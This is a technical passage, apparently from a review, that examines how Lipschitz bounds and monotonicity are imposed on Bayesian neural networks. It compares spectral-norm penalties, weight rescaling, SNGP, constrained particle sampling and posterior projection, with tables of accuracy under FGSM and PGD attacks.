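Blaas and Roberts suggest that a smaller variance may also shrink the gaps between class scores, which would cancel the benefit of a smaller slope. They doubt this explanation because the loss under attack mostly fell with the slope. But that loss is weak evidence against the explanation, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor lowers the loss on misclassified images without changing any prediction, and the constant network, which is useless, has the lowest loss of all.

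The slopes are also only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so they can't certify anything. They are measured between images that are far apart, whereas an attack exploits the slope close to one image.

### Penalising the expected norm

In 2021, Zhang, Hua and colleagues, in *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, added a penalty on the average spectral norm of each layer to the variational loss. Estimating that average by sampling takes a separate norm calculation for every sample, so they penalised an upper limit instead:

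$$\mathbb{E}\|W\| \le \|M\| + c\,\Big(\max_i \|A_{i,:}\| + \max_j \|A_{:,j}\| + \mathbb{E}\max_{i,j}|G_{ij}|\Big).$$

Here $A$ holds the standard deviations of the weights, $A_{i,:}$ and $A_{:,j}$ are its rows and columns, and $G$ is the random part of $W$. For a 1,200 × 1,200 layer in which every standard deviation is 0.01, the three terms in the bracket are about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.05. An epoch of training took 410 seconds, compared with 1,655 for the direct estimate.

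The proof of this inequality in the supplement by Zhang, Hua and colleagues relies on a 2017 conjecture about random matrices, which mathematicians have since proved for this norm. A bigger problem is that the program leaves out the constant $c$ on the grounds that it doesn't depend on the input. But $c$ sets the weight of the spread relative to the mean, so without it the penalised number need not be an upper bound.

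The table shows accuracy (%) without and with the penalty. FGSM is an attack that takes one gradient step, and PGD is a stronger attack that takes many.

| Network and data | Change per pixel | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 0.16 | 97.1 → 96.8 | 9.0 → 43.7 | 4.2 → 9.5 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.08 | 98.9 → 98.7 | 56.0 → 60.3 | 36.5 → 49.2 |
| Dense, FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 84.4 → 78.8 | 24.3 → 31.7 | 19.2 → 29.7 |
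| Convolutional, FashionMNIST | 0.04 | 87.5 → 84.8 | 40.8 → 46.0 | 32.8 → 39.9 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 91.7 → 92.1 | 42.7 → 54.8 | 9.7 → 16.1 |

The penalty helped in every row, making it more consistent than a narrower prior. Its most impressive gain, 35 points for the dense MNIST network, shrank to 5 points under the stronger attack. Training that network on attacked images worked much better, reaching 40.1% under PGD by itself. Adding the penalty raised this to only 40.7%.

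Zhang, Hua and colleagues also proved, for a single linear layer, that a training step with the penalty leaves less uncertainty about the weights than a step without it. They present this as further evidence of robustness, but the penalty acts directly on the standard deviations, so it would reduce them whether or not the data justified more confidence. In their tests, the network's predictions were also less uncertain for attacked images, many of which it misclassified. This makes it harder to use the uncertainty to detect attacks, which is one reason to use a Bayesian network.

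Limiting the average norm doesn't limit the norm of every sample. Blaas and Roberts' formula turns the true average norms into a Lipschitz bound for the mean function, but using it requires calculating those averages after training, because the penalty doesn't determine them.

### Rescaling the distribution or its samples

A classical network can divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. There are two ways to adapt this to a Bayesian network, and they give very different guarantees.

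One can draw a matrix $V$ from the Gaussian and use $V/\|V\|$ as the layer's weight matrix. Every sampled layer then has norm 1, so every sampled network satisfies the bound, as do the mean function and the quantiles. Alternatively, one can divide the mean and standard deviation of every weight by a single number, such as the norm of the mean matrix. The weights are still Gaussian, so no bound holds for every sampled network.

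Dividing the weights by the norm of their mean $M$ doesn't keep the layer's norm within 1, even approximately. Let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors with $u^\top M v = \|M\|$. After the division, $u^\top W v$ is normal with mean 1, so half the samples have $u^\top W v \ge 1$. Since $\|W\| \ge u^\top W v$, at least half the sampled layers reach or exceed the limit. Dividing by $\|M\| + s(\sqrt m + \sqrt n + t)$ would avoid this but make the network flatter.

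Schäfer, Kälber and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header*, put two Bayesian layers with a ReLU between them on top of a pre-trained vision transformer. They describe the limit on these layers both as a "hard" spectral bound and as approximately 1-Lipschitz. Their formula divides the mean and the standard deviation by the same estimated norm. They emphasise that this keeps the distribution Gaussian, but on that description the bound can't be hard.

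The formula does not make it entirely clear whether the norm is computed from the mean or from the sample. If it is computed from the sample, a hard bound is possible, but the rescaled weights are no longer Gaussian. The bound would also require an accurate norm for each new sample. The program runs only one or five steps of the power method per pass, which can underestimate the norm.

Rescaling individual samples is the option that bounds the weights the network uses, although Schäfer and colleagues reject it because they think it leaves the range of possible weights unbounded. It also causes no difficulty for variational inference, because the Gaussian describes $V$, the KL term compares Gaussians over $V$, and the likelihood uses $V/\|V\|$ as part of the network.

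The rescaling seems to have made little difference in the experiments. The team swapped up to 15% of the training labels between similar-looking images from different classes. With 15% swapped, accuracy was 91.2% or 91.3% for the rescaled layers, depending on the number of power steps, compared with 90.7% for the same layers without rescaling and 90.5% for an ordinary transformer. Results varied by about three points between runs and datasets. Under image noise and attacks, the two Bayesian versions had almost the same accuracy, though the rescaled one varied less from run to run.

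Any Lipschitz bound here covers only the two added layers, not the whole network, because the transformer underneath has no known bound. Schäfer and colleagues also call the network "bi-Lipschitz-constrained", meaning that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. The added layers can't satisfy the limit on shrinking, because they turn hundreds of features into between four and eight class scores, and any continuous map into fewer dimensions gives some different inputs the same output.

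### Lipschitz features under a Bayesian last layer

Preserving distances is the main idea of the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. It computes features $h(x)$ with a classical residual network whose layers have limited spectral norms. Only the last layer has a distribution over its weights:

$$f(x) = \beta \cdot \varphi\big(h(x)\big), \qquad \beta \text{ Gaussian},$$

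where $\varphi$ is a fixed set of random cosine functions that make $f$ behave approximately like a Gaussian process. The uncertainty grows as $h(x)$ moves away from the features of the training data. This fails if the network maps an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, a problem known as feature collapse. A lower limit on distances is meant to prevent that.

SNGP uses Lipschitz limits to improve its uncertainty estimates, but it doesn't bound the slope of sampled functions. The weights $\beta$ are Gaussian, so a few samples can be arbitrarily steep even when the features are nearly flat.

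The limits on the features can also be very loose. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $c < 1$, the residual layer $x + g(x)$ scales distances by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. For ten layers with $c = 0.5$, the factor can be anywhere from $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$ to $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. A network could therefore satisfy the limits even if it shrank some distances to a thousandth of their original size, which would practically collapse those features.

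Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, criticise layer-by-layer Lipschitz control as too loose. When they fitted the line $y = 50x$ with a spectrally normalised network, the network needed a Lipschitz limit of about 100, whereas a tight method should need only 50. They add that invertible residual networks can't represent $y = -x$. With one input, each layer is an increasing function, so their composition is also increasing.

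Their alternative controls the whole function with two numbers. It trains a convex network $F$, adds enough curvature to make it $1/\beta$-strongly convex, and computes

$$f(x) = \alpha x + \arg\max_y\,\{y \cdot x - F(y)\}.$$

This function stretches every distance by a factor between $\alpha$ and $\alpha + \beta$ (here $\beta$ is a number, not the last layer's weights). Computing each output requires solving an optimisation problem, and a single function of this kind still can't represent $-x$, because such functions are gradients of convex functions.

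SNGP is a form of deep kernel learning, which places a Gaussian process on learned features. *Augmenting Neural Networks with Priors on Function Values* (2022) cites evidence that deep kernel learning can produce poor uncertainty estimates. Preserving distances addresses one cause of this, but the model still doesn't account for uncertainty about the features, because it fits only one set of them.

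### Distributions over free parameters

Rescaling $V$ to $V/\|V\|$ is one case of a general method, which puts the Gaussian on the free parameters of a classical construction instead of on its weights. Every sampled network then has the property that the construction guarantees, and the inference algorithm needs no changes. The maps to orthogonal matrices can be used in the same way to impose Lipschitz bounds.

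For monotonicity, one could put the Gaussian on the parameters that classical networks turn into non-negative weights. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* reports that networks train better when these parameters are squared than when their absolute values are taken, because the square has a derivative everywhere. Sill's min-max network exponentiates them, according to *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018). The layer by Sartor and colleagues is more convenient because it accepts weights of either sign, so one could put an ordinary Gaussian directly on them.

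Few published Bayesian networks seem to use these maps. This is surprising, because the guarantee is as strong as in a classical network and still holds after averaging and under approximate inference.

### How the map changes the prior

In a Bayesian network, changing the function that maps a free parameter $v$ to a positive weight $w$ changes the model, because the same Gaussian over $v$ then gives a different distribution over $w$. In a classical network, the change affects only how training proceeds, as long as both functions can produce the same weights.

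The table compares three maps for a standard normal $v$. The last column comes from the one-weight model $f(x) = wx$ after observing $y = 0$ once at $x = 1$, with noise variance 1.

| Map | Average weight under the prior | Chance that $w < 0.01$ | Chance that $w > 10$ | Average weight after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = e^v$ | 1.65 | 0.0002% | 1.1% | 0.67 |
| $w = \lvert v\rvert$ | 0.80 | 0.8% | practically 0 | 0.56 |
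| $w = v^2$ | 1.00 | 8% | 0.16% | 0.37 |

The exponential map almost rules out weights near zero, so it suits problems where every input certainly matters. The square map suits problems where many inputs may be irrelevant. With plenty of data, the three posteriors would agree on a single slope, but in a large network the data leave many directions in weight space undetermined, and the choice of map still affects the posterior along those directions.

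Width causes a larger problem. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, all equal to 1. With independent Gaussian weights of mean 0 and variance 1/100, the positive and negative weights largely cancel, and the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Taking the absolute values of the same weights gives a sum with mean 8.0 and standard deviation 0.6. After three such layers, the typical output is around 500.

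Dividing by 100 instead of 10 corrects the size, but the sum then has mean 0.80 and standard deviation only 0.06. As the layer grows wider, the prior concentrates around a single slope, because independent positive weights average out. A modeller who intended the prior only to keep the output from falling would also have specified how fast it rises. Multiplying each layer by one shared random factor restores some of the uncertainty, since that factor doesn't average out.

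Maps for Lipschitz bounds have similar side effects. With one weight, $v/|v|$ is either 1 or $-1$, so the prior contains only the two steepest functions that the bound allows. Rescaling only when $|v|$ exceeds 1 leaves 68% of the samples unchanged but maps the other 32% to exactly 1 or $-1$. Mapping a square Gaussian matrix to the nearest orthogonal matrix works better, because the result is uniformly distributed over the orthogonal matrices if the entries are independent with mean 0 and equal variance.

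The construction of Kitouni and colleagues, which adds $L$ times each chosen input to an $L$-Lipschitz network $g$, would make every sampled network both monotone and Lipschitz-bounded. If the prior over $g$ is symmetric around zero, the prior mean function has slope $L$ in each chosen input, which is the middle of the allowed range from 0 to $2L$. Favouring this middle slope may be reasonable, but it is again a belief about the function that the user never stated.

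### Sampling near-monotone weights

Another approach keeps ordinary weights and confines the samples to a region where the network is nearly monotone. Liu, Tong and Liu, in *Sampling with Trustworthy Constraints*, did this in 2021 for the COMPAS reoffending data. For a set $S$ of monotone inputs and $N$ training points, they measure how far a network breaks the rule by

$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \in S}\max\!\Big(0,\,-\frac{\partial f_w}{\partial x_j}(x_i)\Big),$$

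and look for the distribution closest to the posterior that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\ell(w)] \le \varepsilon$. Their algorithms move a group of particles towards probable weights as usual, and add a push of strength $\lambda$ against the gradient of $\ell$. In one version, $\lambda$ grows as long as the average violation exceeds $\varepsilon$. The other calculates at each step the $\lambda$ that makes the violation shrink at a chosen rate. The second version tended to enforce the rule more strictly, on both the training data and the test data.

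The constraint averages violations over both inputs and networks. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it allows a network to have a slope of $-1$ at 1% of the training points. It also allows 199 of 200 networks to be monotone at the training points while the last has an average violation of 2. Liu, Tong and Liu acknowledge that their method enforces constraints only on the training set.

Averaging the violation over networks is less of a flaw if people use only the mean prediction. The negative part of an average slope is at most the average of the negative parts, so the mean function's violation at the training points is also at most $\varepsilon$. Someone who draws one network and keeps using it needs a stronger condition.

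*Functional Gradient Flows for Constrained Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides one by requiring $\ell(w) \le \varepsilon$ for each particle. Particles outside the permitted region move down the gradient of $\ell$ until they enter it. Inside, a trained network directs them towards the posterior, and a boundary condition stops them from leaving. The paper compares this method with the two particle methods from 2021 and with MIED, another constrained sampler, using 200 networks of 50 hidden units each. Each cell gives test accuracy in per cent, followed by the percentage of particles outside the region.

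| Limit $\varepsilon$ | Growing $\lambda$ (2021) | Calculated $\lambda$ (2021) | MIED | Boundary method (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64.7 / 0.5 | 64.9 / 0 | 59.6 / 3 | 66.1 / 0 |
| 0.01 | 64.5 / 0 | 65.0 / 0 | 59.0 / 5 | 66.0 / 0 |
| 0.005 | 64.5 / 0 | 65.0 / 0 | 58.6 / 6 | 65.9 / 0 |

Tightening the limit tenfold hardly affected accuracy. The older methods also kept almost every particle inside, although they control only the average. But in a larger network with 100 hidden units, 24% of the particles were outside at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ with the growing $\lambda$. The boundary method again had none outside and the best accuracy, 65.3%. On blog comments, with 13,903 weights per network, all four methods kept every particle inside, and the errors ranged from 0.204 for the boundary method to 0.217.

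These networks are less accurate on COMPAS than the classical monotone networks compared earlier, which scored between 67.8% and 69.5% and mostly had a guarantee for every input. Differences in data splits and network size may account for some of this. The Bayesian versions also provide uncertainty estimates, but the main comparison reports only accuracy and likelihood, so it doesn't show whether those estimates are reliable.

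The 2024 condition still averages over the training points, so a network inside the region isn't necessarily monotone. With networks this small, one could check each for monotonicity. The integer program of Xingchao Liu and colleagues checked a network with 100 hidden units in under four seconds, so checking 200 such networks would take less than 14 minutes. If enough of them pass, keeping only those would leave a finite Bayesian ensemble that is monotone everywhere.

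Huang and colleagues suggest a looser rule for time series, which deliberately allows small fluctuations around a rising trend. Limiting the average violation is therefore sensible in this case.

### Projecting posterior samples

Statisticians who use Gaussian processes can impose monotonicity more simply by ignoring it during inference and correcting each sample afterwards. *Bayesian Monotone Regression using Gaussian Process Projection* (2013) draws functions from an unconstrained posterior and replaces each with the nearest monotone function. If a sampled function has the values 1, 3, 2 and 4 at four equally spaced inputs, the nearest non-decreasing values are 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. *Convergence Rates for Bayesian Estimation and Testing in Monotone Regression* (2020) does the same with step functions, whose unconstrained posterior is especially easy to compute.

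If the true function is monotone, correcting a sample by moving it to the nearest monotone function never takes it further from the true function, because monotone functions form a convex set.

The 2013 paper also proves that the corrected distribution is the posterior under some prior, and concludes that the method is properly Bayesian. This makes the method Bayesian only in a weak sense. Dividing the corrected posterior by the likelihood gives such a prior, but that prior depends on the data, so it doesn't describe what anybody believed before seeing it.

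Projection and conditioning also give different answers. Suppose the one-weight model on the interval from $-1$ to 1 has a normal posterior for $w$ with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The nearest monotone function to a falling line is a flat one, so projection turns 31% of the samples into the constant zero, and the average slope becomes 0.70. Conditioning discards the falling lines instead, which gives an average slope of 1.01. It uses monotonicity as evidence, which makes the remaining lines more probable, while projection corrects each line separately.

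*Posterior Projection for Inference in Constrained Spaces* (2018) extends the idea to other constraints, including functions that are both monotone and bounded. It can use the posterior variances to measure distance, so the correction changes values more where they are more uncertain. Standard optimisation software can compute the result.

One could project the sampled functions of a Bayesian network, but this doesn't seem to be common. The result is a table of values on a grid rather than a network, and the table grows exponentially with the number of input variables. One could project only the values at the input points of interest, but then adding another point can change the earlier predictions. The envelope of Sivaraman and colleagues avoids the grid, but each prediction would need a slow solver call for every sampled network.

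### How far the remark of 2020 still holds

| Method | What holds for sampled networks | What holds for the mean function |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller prior variance | No fixed bound | A Lipschitz bound, often loose |
| Penalty on average norms | No fixed bound | A Lipschitz bound, once someone computes the averages |
| Distribution rescaled by the mean's norm | Each layer reaches or exceeds the limit in at least half | No bound of 1 |
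| Each sample rescaled | The Lipschitz bound | The Lipschitz bound |
| Bayesian last layer on Lipschitz features | No fixed bound | A Lipschitz bound, often loose |
| Monotone architecture with free parameters | Monotonicity | Monotonicity |
| Near-monotone sampling, 2021 | Small violations on average, at training points | Small violations on average, at training points |
| Near-monotone sampling, 2024 | Small violations in each network, at training points | Small violations on average, at training points |
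| Projection | Monotonicity on the grid | Monotonicity on the grid |

Yang and colleagues remarked that work on Lipschitz smoothness and monotonicity concentrated on classical networks, but this was outdated within about a year. By then, Blaas and Roberts had studied Lipschitz continuity in Bayesian networks, and Liu, Tong and Liu had trained Bayesian networks that were nearly monotone. Zhang, Hua and colleagues had introduced a Lipschitz penalty and called their method the first to apply a Lipschitz constraint to Bayesian networks.

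The remark is still fairly accurate about hard guarantees. None of the experiments above on Bayesian networks produced sampled networks that provably obey a useful Lipschitz bound, or monotonicity, at every input. Classical research, by contrast, has produced Lipschitz-bounded networks with billions of parameters and monotone architectures that need no verification.

Unbounded Gaussian weights don't explain this gap, because known mathematics is enough to avoid them by placing the distribution over free parameters instead. Choosing a sensible prior over the resulting functions is harder, as the wide layers with positive weights show. Demand may also be low, since people who want certificates usually want one fast network, while those who want uncertainty estimates often accept a constraint that holds only on average.
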